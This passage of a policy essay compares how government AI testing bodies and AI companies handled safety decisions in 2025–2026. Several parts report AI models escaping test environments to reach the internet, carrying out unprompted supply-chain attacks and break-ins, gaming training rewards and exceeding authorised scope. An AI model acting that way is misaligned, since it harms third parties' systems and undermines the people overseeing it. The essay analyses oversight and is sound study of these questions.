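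Industry self-regulation has a mixed record. In 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members of Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's environmental programme, were improving no faster than other companies, and possibly more slowly. The programme had no real penalties. Nuclear power did better. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators set up an institute that inspected and graded every plant. Poor grades could raise a plant's insurance costs, and the institute was backed by a federal regulator that could shut a plant down. The accord looks more like the chemical programme, because a company that fails its audit faces no automatic consequences.

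Companies sometimes report their own failures, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when their agents broke into other companies' systems. This supports the case for self-policing, but both companies already had safety teams and internal controls, which did not prevent the break-ins.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, so its 120-day report is due around 1 February 2027. Officials said the force would leave managing AI risks mainly to industry, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Under its charter, the force is to review how the government learns about hacks and other AI incidents. Trump promises that the force will also consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names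 national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

Its leader, Jay Clayton, told the *Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high" and that being first would help America deal with AI's other risks. The worry about rivals is reasonable, but he did not explain how being first would help with the other risks, and a country in a hurry to stay ahead may have less time for testing. The members include Vance, Bessent and Wiles. Sacks, an outside participant, will help advise on the government's role in AI less than a year after helping to stop the May signing.

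The White House can extend the force's work or transfer its functions to an agency. The testing centre would be an obvious choice because it helped write the government's guidance on AI incidents, but press reports do not list any of its staff among the force's participants.

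## How AI bodies fared in the UK, the European Union and elsewhere

The White House changed the American testing centre in 2025 and 2026 without needing a vote in Congress. Other governments were also moving from talk of AI safety towards growth and national security in those years, but their AI bodies had different legal powers. If the American centre suffered because no law protected it, bodies established by law should have done better, and Britain's institute, which also has no statutory basis, should have done about as badly.

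### Britain's institute under three prime ministers

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's Conservative prime minister, announced the AI Safety Institute in October 2023. He said in the same speech that humanity could lose control of AI in the most unlikely but extreme cases, and that Britain would not rush to regulate. The institute grew out of a taskforce his government had set up that year with £100 million. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the founding document from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, combined hopes for health care and productivity with plans to test advanced systems for misuse, harm to society and loss of control.

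Labour won the election of July 2024 and kept the institute. This fits Greasley and Hanretty's finding that British governments were hardly more likely to close bodies founded by their opponents, but it is weak evidence for it. Labour had campaigned on binding rules for the few companies that make the most powerful models, so it had no reason to oppose the people who tested those models.

The government never brought in those rules. In March 2025 the technology minister, Clark, told Parliament that the government still had an ambition to legislate on the most powerful systems (Clark, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). When an MP asked that July whether the institute would get statutory powers, she replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, and made no commitment on the institute (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

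By then the institute had a new name. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that it would become the AI Security Institute. Vice President Vance had given his Paris speech three days earlier, and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration. The speech may have influenced the date or the wording more than the decision, even though the timing looks like a gesture to Washington. Kyle also announced a new team to study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office, which officials could hardly have planned in three days. Britain also dropped "safety" almost four months before the Americans did, so it can't have been copying their new name.

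In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained the changes to the institute's remit. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which he left to other programmes in his department. It would do more on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and take a leading part in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers had published the weights. It would still cover chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. He also kept possible dangers from the models themselves, as well as from people misusing them, in the remit, and cited the *International AI Safety Report* led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

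The government was therefore only partly right when it said at the time that the institute's work "won't change" (quoted by Jennings-Trace in *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*). Social harms became a lower priority in both countries. Kyle's letter was more explicit about loss of control than the American task list of June 2025, which specified "demonstrable" risks.

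Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Labour prime minister in July 2026 and abolished the institute's parent department. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* announced that the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, alongside a new AI taskforce and a prime ministerial adviser on AI. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gained the right to attend cabinet. According to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations. The institute had over 100 technical staff before the move. Ministers gave the same figure in October, but it is too rough to show whether anyone left.

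In 2026 the British and American governments were both bringing their AI testing bodies closer to the head of government. Burnham's government published a fact sheet about the British change in his first week, while most of what is known about the American one comes from unnamed officials.

### Money, tests and an incident of its own

The institute's funding grew under Labour. It was due to receive £240 million from the government's 2025 spending plans, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, and its website has listed its funding as £66 million a year, or about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. In October 2026, HM Treasury promised another £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) but did not say over what period, so the annual increase is not yet known.

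Narayan had announced some of the government's other plans for AI security in a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. Narayan (2026) declared that Britain was crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence". Two weeks earlier, Trump had ordered his agencies to adopt the term "super intelligence". Both governments made very large claims about how powerful AI had become, but Britain increased funding for its testing body, while the US renamed its own. Burnham had talked much less about AI than Starmer, who had presented it as a source of economic growth. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) lists the new prime minister's priorities as the cost of living, regional power and social care. A leader's statements about AI's capabilities seem to be a poor guide to how he will treat the body that measures them.

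The British institute also kept publishing findings about American models after the White House had reportedly told its own centre to stop. On 28 September 2026 it reported on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested in a simulated network with OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model carried out an unprompted supply-chain attack on targets outside its task, tampering with software that others would install. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). This was plainly unwelcome news about a leading company's newest product, although the result reflects what the model can do more than what customers would see, because the filters were off and the target was simulated.

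The institute also disclosed that during the summer one of its own test agents did things its operators had not intended, in an environment deliberately given internet access. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that the institute had stopped the relevant work, investigated, published the results and begun to tighten its controls. The institute mostly checked its own conduct in this case, although a testing body that runs dangerous experiments also needs oversight.

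### What Washington could do to a British institute

The biggest threat to the institute's work in September 2026 came from the White House, which asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from British testers until the US government had examined them. An American official said that the companies were American and that the government wanted to secure US systems first, according to a Politico report relayed in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

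The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, had already told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release but had no access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said that only certain US organisations had the model. The company may have been complying with Washington's request, which June's export controls gave it reason to treat as more than a suggestion, or it may have made its own commercial or security decision.

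News that Trump had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from the UK institute broke in the week Prime Minister Burnham was at the United Nations, proposing that the institute take a leading role in international AI safety. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". Burnham's endorsement could not get the institute access to a model that the US government wanted to withhold.

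The dispute was short. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he says that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

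### Parliament asks for a law

A British law could require companies that sell in Britain to submit their models for testing, though it could not stop the US government from forbidding them to do so. The British government has not proposed such a law. Narayan's September statement listed a cyber security bill, new programmes and official guidance, but no bill on frontier AI.

A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a single regulator able to enforce it. The committee pointed out in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that developers deal with the institute voluntarily and that it "has no statutory power". The committee's chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, introduced a bill that month to ban artificial superintelligence. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, and such bills seldom pass without the government's support.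 In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's protection against AI risks, including the lack of legal powers to access models and to stop dangerous ones.

Narayan promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary", which leaves ministers free to decide when legislation is needed. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, replied in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

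The lack of a statute has also made the institute less answerable to MPs. In July 2026 the Commons business committee asked to meet its staff for an inquiry. In September the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that the institute had then offered a date when Parliament was not sitting. This may just have been poor administration during a reorganisation. But a law setting out the institute's duties could also require it to report to Parliament, making it harder for the institute or its ministers to delay answering MPs.

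### The EU's AI Office and the Digital Omnibus

The European Union's AI Office has the legal powers that the British committees want. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the Office in early 2024, and the AI Act became law that summer. The Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, separately from the products built with them.

Every developer of such a model must document how the model works and publish a summary of its training data, with some exceptions for open models. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Under the Act, a model counts as one of the most capable by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, though the Commission can add or remove models.

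These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them against new models from 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office can demand documents and, if they don't settle the matter, test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer has to give access, including to source code if necessary. The Commission can then order the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

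The Office cannot use these powers independently of the Commission's leaders, because the Act defines it as a function of the Commission and the legal powers belong to the Commission as a whole. A future Commission could reorganise the Office, reassign its head or give it less to do, but it could not cancel the enforcement powers or the companies' duties without the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

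In 2025 and 2026 the European Commission won agreement to postpone part of the EU's AI Act. Strict rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets credit, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2025 dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier answered that there would be no pause and no grace period. That November the Commission proposed a delay in a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus.

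The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules would have applied. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postponed most of them to 2 December 2027, and postponed the rules for AI in already regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

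Supporters of the delay argued that the technical standards telling companies how to comply were late, and that many countries had not yet chosen the authorities to enforce the rules. Opponents answered that legislators were rewarding companies and governments for being slow, and that people denied jobs or loans because of faulty software would wait longer for protection. Both arguments have some force, but the late standards do not explain why the Commission had so recently ruled out a pause. Pressure from industry and Washington, and the Commission's own worry about Europe's competitiveness, probably mattered too.

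The rules for general-purpose models took effect on time. The Commission's proposal even expanded the AI Office's job to include supervising many AI products built on their maker's own models. The Office's powers survived a deregulatory period because they were set in statute, although the same legislators postponed duties that companies found expensive. But the powers had not been used, which made them easy to preserve. Four months after enforcement began, it was too early to know whether the Commission would order a large American company to withdraw a model over White House objections.

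In May 2025, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said she expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026. In November, dozens of scientists asked her to retract the claim, days before the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk AI. Her forecast does little to explain the proposed delay, since someone who believed it might have wanted the rules sooner.

### Canada and South Korea

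Canada launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with CA$50 million over five years. The institute had no basis in statute, and the government's separate AI bill died when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament in January 2025. Mark Carney, also a Liberal, replaced him in March. Carney's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in June that Canada should stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". His words resembled Vance's, but the institute kept its name and its research programme that year. The change in tone seems to have affected the prospects for a new law much more than the institute, perhaps because CA$10 million a year was too little to be worth cutting.

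South Korea changed its governing party as well as its leader. It opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state research centre. A month later, with President Yoon Suk Yeol impeached and suspended, the National Assembly passed an AI law by 260 votes to 1. Under the law, the science minister "may" run an AI safety institute, so the institute has a legal basis but no minister is obliged to keep it. The law leaves investigations and fines to the ministry.

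Lee Jae-myung, from the rival Democratic Party, won the presidency in June 2025 and promised to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers. His government kept the institute and brought the law into force on schedule in January 2026, but promised not to impose fines for at least a year. As in the EU, the law stayed in place but burdened companies less than planned. But Lee's party already had a majority in the assembly that passed the law, and had voted for it, so his treatment of the law is weak evidence of what a hostile president would do.

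### The network loses the word "safety"

Ten governments, counting the EU as one, formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024, and the United States hosted its first meeting that November. The members ran joint tests, partly to find out why two institutes can get different results from the same model. In December 2025 they renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator.

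The new name suited a US government that disliked the word "safety", and it may have helped to keep the Americans involved. It also fairly described the joint tests, which were mostly about method. When the network dropped "safety", Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore still had the word in the names of their own bodies. India had named a new body the AI Safety Institute in January 2025, two weeks before Britain gave up that name.

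### Comparing the bodies

| | UK AISI | EU AI Office | Canada | South Korea | US centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Ministers' decision | Commission decision, with powers from the AI Act | Government decision | Law says a minister may run it | Department's decision |
| Budget | About £66m a year, with £120m more promised | Part of the Commission's budget | CA$50m over five years | Part of a state research centre | $10m a year from Congress |
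| Power to compel | None | Can demand documents and model access; Commission can fine | None | None; the ministry can fine | None |
| Publication record | Tests of named models, including American ones | Mainly guidance and a code of practice | Research and joint tests | Mainly joint tests | Few model assessments since June 2026, all of Chinese models |
| Renaming | Once, in 2025 | None | None by end of 2025 | None by end of 2025 | Twice |
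| Effect of a change of government | Survived in 2024; new department in 2026 under the same party | Not tested; same Commission president throughout | Survived a new leader from the same party | Survived a new ruling party | Survived with new priorities |

UK AISI publishes unwelcome findings about American models, while the American centre apparently cannot, even though the two bodies have nearly the same legal position. The lack of a statute therefore cannot by itself explain why publication halted in the US. British ministers could have stopped UK AISI from publishing just as easily, but chose not to.

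British ministers may have had less reason to silence their institute. GPT-6 Astra's developer is American, so a report on the model does not embarrass a British company. Ministers also want the institute to give Britain influence abroad, which would be hard if it could not speak publicly. Transformer reports that the institute works with other agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre, whereas *The Wall Street Journal*'s sources described officials in Washington competing over who should judge AI models. Size may be another reason, since a larger staff can publish more. A comparison of two countries cannot show which of these differences mattered.

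All five bodies survived, but that is weak evidence that they were safe from closure. By December 2026 their combined age was about 13 years. If each had faced a 10 per cent risk of closure every year, more than twice the average Lewis found for American agencies, the chance of all five surviving would still be about 25 per cent (0.9 to the power of 13). With a 20 per cent yearly risk, it would be 5 per cent.

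The calculation also does not account for how closely connected the bodies are, since their governments partly copied Britain and then watched what Washington did. The British, American and South Korean bodies have each faced a new ruling party that also controlled the legislature, but in Britain and South Korea that party had supported rules for AI. Only the American centre passed to a government that opposed its predecessor's AI policy, and no statute protected it. No hostile government has yet inherited an AI body with strong statutory powers, so there is no evidence of how such a body would fare.

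## How safety decisions inside AI companies differ

The British and American testing bodies can examine a new AI model, but neither can stop its release. The company that built the model usually decides whether to release it. Companies also decide when to pause training, what to test for and how much to tell outsiders. OpenAI and Anthropic made several such decisions in 2026. The record only partly supports the optimistic view that companies respond to evidence while politicians respond to votes.

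### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards needed at each. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still ruled out training or deploying a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

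Anthropic (2026) released a rewritten policy, version 3.0, without that promise on 24 February 2026. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer could no longer do useful safety research.

Suppose, for illustration, that a careful developer's model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a careless rival's has a 4 per cent chance, so the total risk is about 5 per cent. If the careful developer pauses, the total falls to 4 per cent, unless its absence makes the rival more dangerous. Anthropic's argument works only if the pause would raise the rival's risk above 5 per cent, perhaps because the rival had relied on the careful developer's research. This is possible, but the policy contains no estimate of the effect.

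Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It dropped the promise because of a forecast about competitors, and that forecast suited it commercially. In the company's favour, it announced the change openly, and a promise it expected to break under pressure would have given the public false comfort.

Anthropic still makes a narrower promise to delay a "highly capable" model until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models have contained the risk, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress.

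Anthropic revised that definition in April and again in July. The current version excludes a steady pace of progress, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help. Anthropic says the threshold has been difficult to define, which is believable, but it also decides when its own promise applies. In other cases, it says it would "strongly consider" a pause, which is a weak commitment.

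Anthropic's board must approve any change to the policy. By comparison, the European Commission needed the European Parliament and the member states to agree to postpone part of the AI Act, and that took eight months.

### What the companies paused, and for how long

| Decision | Trigger | Evidence the company gave | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, February 2026 | Expected competition from less careful developers | An argument about competition | Still in force in July |
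| OpenAI pauses some training, announced 18 August | The attack on Hugging Face; signs of dangerous hacking ability in its Astra model | Findings from the incident and early cyber tests | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August |
| Anthropic pauses outside cyber tests and some training, announced 31 August | Its models' break-ins during tests | A review of test records | Several weeks for the training; some of it had not resumed by 31 August |
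| OpenAI pauses training and internal use of its most capable models, September | A research model reached the internet | The incident, then attempts to break its own defences | 11 days |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, reported 28 September | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Internal tests, known from press reports | Open-ended when reported |

In its first, partial pause, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results, on its latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's new alarm system, under which staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes after the most serious kind of alert. Monitoring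 adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it covers.

Gina Neff, who directs a technology and democracy centre at Cambridge University, called the announcement "the case for safety by press release", according to tbreak. Her criticism is harsh on the engineering, but outsiders could not independently confirm exactly what had stopped.

Nolan (2026) counted Anthropic as the second leading developer to reveal a pause. Its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cyber tests because a contractor's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. UK AISI then reported the incident with its own test agent, which ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the setup of the test environment.

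A company can hold far more evidence than any government tester and still not examine it until a rival discloses an incident. Anthropic had the records of these break-ins all along, but the earliest, in April, went unnoticed for roughly three months, as Representative Casar, a Texas Democrat, complained in a letter to the company. He noted that Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident.

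It was at first unclear why OpenAI paused training its latest models in September. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) noted that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. OpenAI later explained that a research model had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the pause ended on 1 October after 11 days, so it must have begun around 20 September, five days before the announcement. OpenAI took another three weeks to say that the pause had ended.

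The pause produced useful evidence. OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its own research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws before it resumed training.

The shelved release is the least documented of these decisions. According to Reuters, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but held it back after internal safety tests. Withholding a finished product for an unknown period probably hurts a company more than a two-week pause, so this is good evidence of caution, though the test results do not seem to be public.

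### Boards, trustees and committees

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a senior employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development can go ahead. They then report the decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The board and the trust must approve the decision only if it depends heavily on the argument that rivals are creating similar risks anyway.

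The trust's greatest power is to choose some of Anthropic's directors. Since April 2026 it has also been able to demand an outside review of a risk report and veto the choice of reviewer. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, so the trust protects safety decisions better against an impatient chief executive than against united shareholders.

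OpenAI has an internal advisory group that recommends safeguards to its leaders, and a Safety and Security Committee on the board of the non-profit foundation that controls the company. When OpenAI reorganised its business in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general got the company to commit to letting the committee halt a release. OpenAI would risk a dispute with her if it removed that power, so a public official protects this internal check.

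A board's formal power may be hard to use. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days with a largely new board. A director who wants to stop a release has to consider whether employees and investors would accept that decision.

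Employees can also act as a check. Anthropic shares complete risk reports with at least 200 of them, lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously, and promises not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns. Until July, it shared the complete reports with all staff who had ordinary clearance, but it changed this, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some information.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, showed how uncertain this protection can be. OpenAI says they broke rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, the non-profit evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack,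 although talking to METR was his job.

Outsiders cannot confirm either account. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company suspected a leak about the design of its models, which would be a legitimate concern. The three say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. The dispute resembles the one over Rick Bright, the American health official who also lost his post after sharing information outside his organisation. Bright could take his case to a federal office that protects whistleblowers. California's law on frontier AI protects some developers' employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or to responsible colleagues, but it does not list private evaluators as recipients.

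### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

The non-profits METR and Redwood Research are the best-known outside evaluators in these cases. OpenAI (2026) asked both to assess its models' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack and said they would publish the terms of their work. METR released a detailed report in late August.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to go further and let outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The idea is that evaluators who see daily work can notice problems the company left out of its reports. For example, they might learn that staff ignored warnings while training a model, which they might never discover if they received only the finished model.

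In October Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access", including office space, hardware and internal tools. It told employees to share information with them, except for the designs of its models, which it feared might leak. OpenAI ran a trial with researchers from METR and Redwood, who found several new weaknesses in its internal systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

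The exception for model designs matters because some designs make a model harder to monitor. Many current models write out their reasoning in words that monitors can read. The dismissed researchers had warned colleagues at OpenAI about possible new designs that would be more capable but harder to understand. An evaluator who cannot see the design may struggle to judge whether monitoring will still work.

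Anthropic's policy also provides for outside reviews of its risk reports. Reviewers cannot have a financial stake in the company. They get a nearly complete copy of the report and can publish their disagreements. But Anthropic is required to commission a review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers a highly capable model and omits important information. A separate yearly review checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

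Companies can end all these arrangements. Anthropic would need its board to change the review rules, and either company would face criticism if it removed METR's staff, but no outsider appears to have a legal right to keep the staff there.

### The six points side by side

| | AI company | Government, when it changes an official body |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief executive and senior safety staff; sometimes the board | President, minister or agency head; the legislature for laws and budgets |
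| What they gain or lose | Revenue, investors, staff and a lead over rivals | Votes, allies, blame and control of policy |
| What evidence they see | Full records of their own models, but little about rivals' | What companies share, plus classified intelligence |
| How fast they can reverse | Hours for a pause; a board decision for a policy | A day for a minister's order; months or years for a law |
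| Whom they must tell | Directors, and some authorities after serious incidents | Legislators, auditors and people who request records, though officials can classify findings |
| Who can challenge them | Directors, investors and staff; courts in limited cases | Courts, legislators, inspectors and voters |

Companies have more evidence, but they choose which tests to run and how to describe the results. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking ability. In a test inspired by the Hugging Face attack, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to compromise surrounding systems in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that best follows its developers' intentions.

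Four weeks later UK AISI published the opposite ranking. In its simulated network, Astra attacked targets outside its task more than four times as often as Sol. Both sets of tests had cyber safeguards switched off, but the scenarios differed, so both results may be correct. Anyone who relied only on OpenAI's document would have expected Astra to be the safer model, which is a strong argument for official tests that the developer does not design.

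The law now limits what companies can keep secret. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and to follow the safety frameworks they publish under state law. The EU has its own reporting rules. OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how it meets such duties, while its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond them (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic also keeps its legal compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company can therefore drop a voluntary promise without necessarily breaking the law.

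On 10 August, Representative Casar and dozens of colleagues in Congress asked OpenAI and Anthropic for the logs of their incidents. Both companies answered some questions but did not release the logs, according to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). Casar says Anthropic also did not disclose how often its models had exceeded their authorised limits inside the company over the past year. A letter from individual members has no legal force, but a congressional committee can issue a subpoena, and Casar's party will control the House committees from January 2027.

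Official records laws do not guarantee openness either. The White House gave no public reason for stopping the American centre's model assessments, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic published long explanations of their pauses. Journalists and legislators have more legal ways to challenge a government's silence than a company's, but in 2026 they learned more from the companies.

### Evidence, revenue and votes

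The best support for the idea that companies follow evidence comes from how they responded to problems that outsiders didn't know about. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. Public pressure can hardly explain either decision, since Anthropic didn't describe them in detail until August.

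Commercial interest could explain these decisions, though. A model that learns to cheat in training is also likely to cheat on customers' tasks, so fixing the problem improves the product. Anthropic's later research suggests that the fix may also have prevented something worse. The company deliberately trained a model in 80 flawed environments, and in simulations the model broke out of its test area and attacked other systems. Few outsiders could run that experiment, because they lack the environments and the computing power.

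The summer pauses are weaker evidence because they followed widely reported incidents, so fear of lawsuits, regulation or lost customers would also have led to them. The February policy change points the other way, because Anthropic gave competition as its reason and cited no finding that its models had become safer. In September OpenAI judged its own safeguards good enough to release Astra, a model it had just placed in its highest risk category for hacking, although it limited access to the most dangerous abilities.

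Companies sometimes report facts that hurt them. Anthropic's August risk report raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for eleven months, across 133 million contractor chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap ended in April, roughly four months before the public heard about it.

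Votes do not always determine what politicians do. Most Americans in the Quinnipiac poll wanted stricter guardrails on AI, but Trump kept the main safety measures voluntary and said the country was not going to be "putting on brakes". President Ford's officials stopped the swine flu vaccinations when the evidence turned against them. Companies and governments both seem readiest to act when a failure is visible and the remedy can be carried out quickly. Both find it hardest to keep promises that require large sacrifices over a long time.

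### How companies and official testers depend on each other

Official testers need companies to give them unreleased models with the safeguards switched off. Companies can benefit too. Anthropic credited the American centre and UK AISI with materially improving the security of its systems. It later admitted that its own pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment as severe as the break-ins revealed.

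A company's caution can interrupt outside scrutiny. When Anthropic paused external cyber tests of unreleased models, it reduced the chance of another break-in but also kept outsiders from finding hacking risks in those models for a time. The company then asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to accept rules such as sealing the test environment and monitoring each run. The rules are sensible, and UK AISI's own incident shows that official testers need some, but it is awkward for a company to set the conditions for those testing its models.

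Companies also lobby over who tests them. OpenAI lobbied for the American centre, and other technology leaders lobbied against the draft of the June order. Company warnings influence political leaders too, because leaders often have to base their statements about AI on company claims they cannot check. Anthropic's account of Mythos alarmed the administration in the spring. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) quotes a White House official as saying that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay the release. An article on Representative Lieu's official website combines OpenAI's warning with an explanation of a proposed AI Kill Switch Act.

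A company's warning can be true even if it also serves the company's interests, by advertising how powerful a product is or encouraging rules that rivals would find harder to meet. But many employees also want the government to solve the problem of competition that Anthropic described in its policy. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a post in which Jasmine Wang says that she and 1,385 others signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. She guesses that the signatories made up 8 to 10 per cent of all staff at the leading developers.

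### What private evaluators cannot replace

METR told the public more about the Hugging Face attack than the American testing centre did. A private evaluator does not need a minister's permission to publish, and a president cannot dismiss its director. This is a considerable advantage for a country whose official testers have lost much of their freedom to publish.

A private evaluator works under terms that the company has agreed to. Like anyone else, it must answer questions from Congress only if a committee subpoenas it, and citizens cannot use public records laws to request its files. If two companies give their evaluators different access, the public may not be able to compare the results. A public body could ask every developer for the same access, but it could not require this without a law.

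Evaluators also depend on what employees tell them. After the dismissals at OpenAI, Wang said she worried that staff would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Government testers who question company staff face the same problem, but a law could protect employees who speak to them.

The government also has information and powers that METR lacks. If an official tester finds that a model can break into hospital networks, it can compare the finding with classified intelligence about who is attacking hospitals, and cybersecurity officials can warn the hospitals before the model is released. A private evaluator could give the same warning only if its agreement with the developer allowed it, and it could not order anyone to act.

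## When political control is legitimate, and what protects a body

Official testers can use classified intelligence and legal powers that private evaluators lack, but their directors are unelected. Voters choose a president or governing party to set policy, so these leaders have good reasons to want control over the testers.

### The case for control

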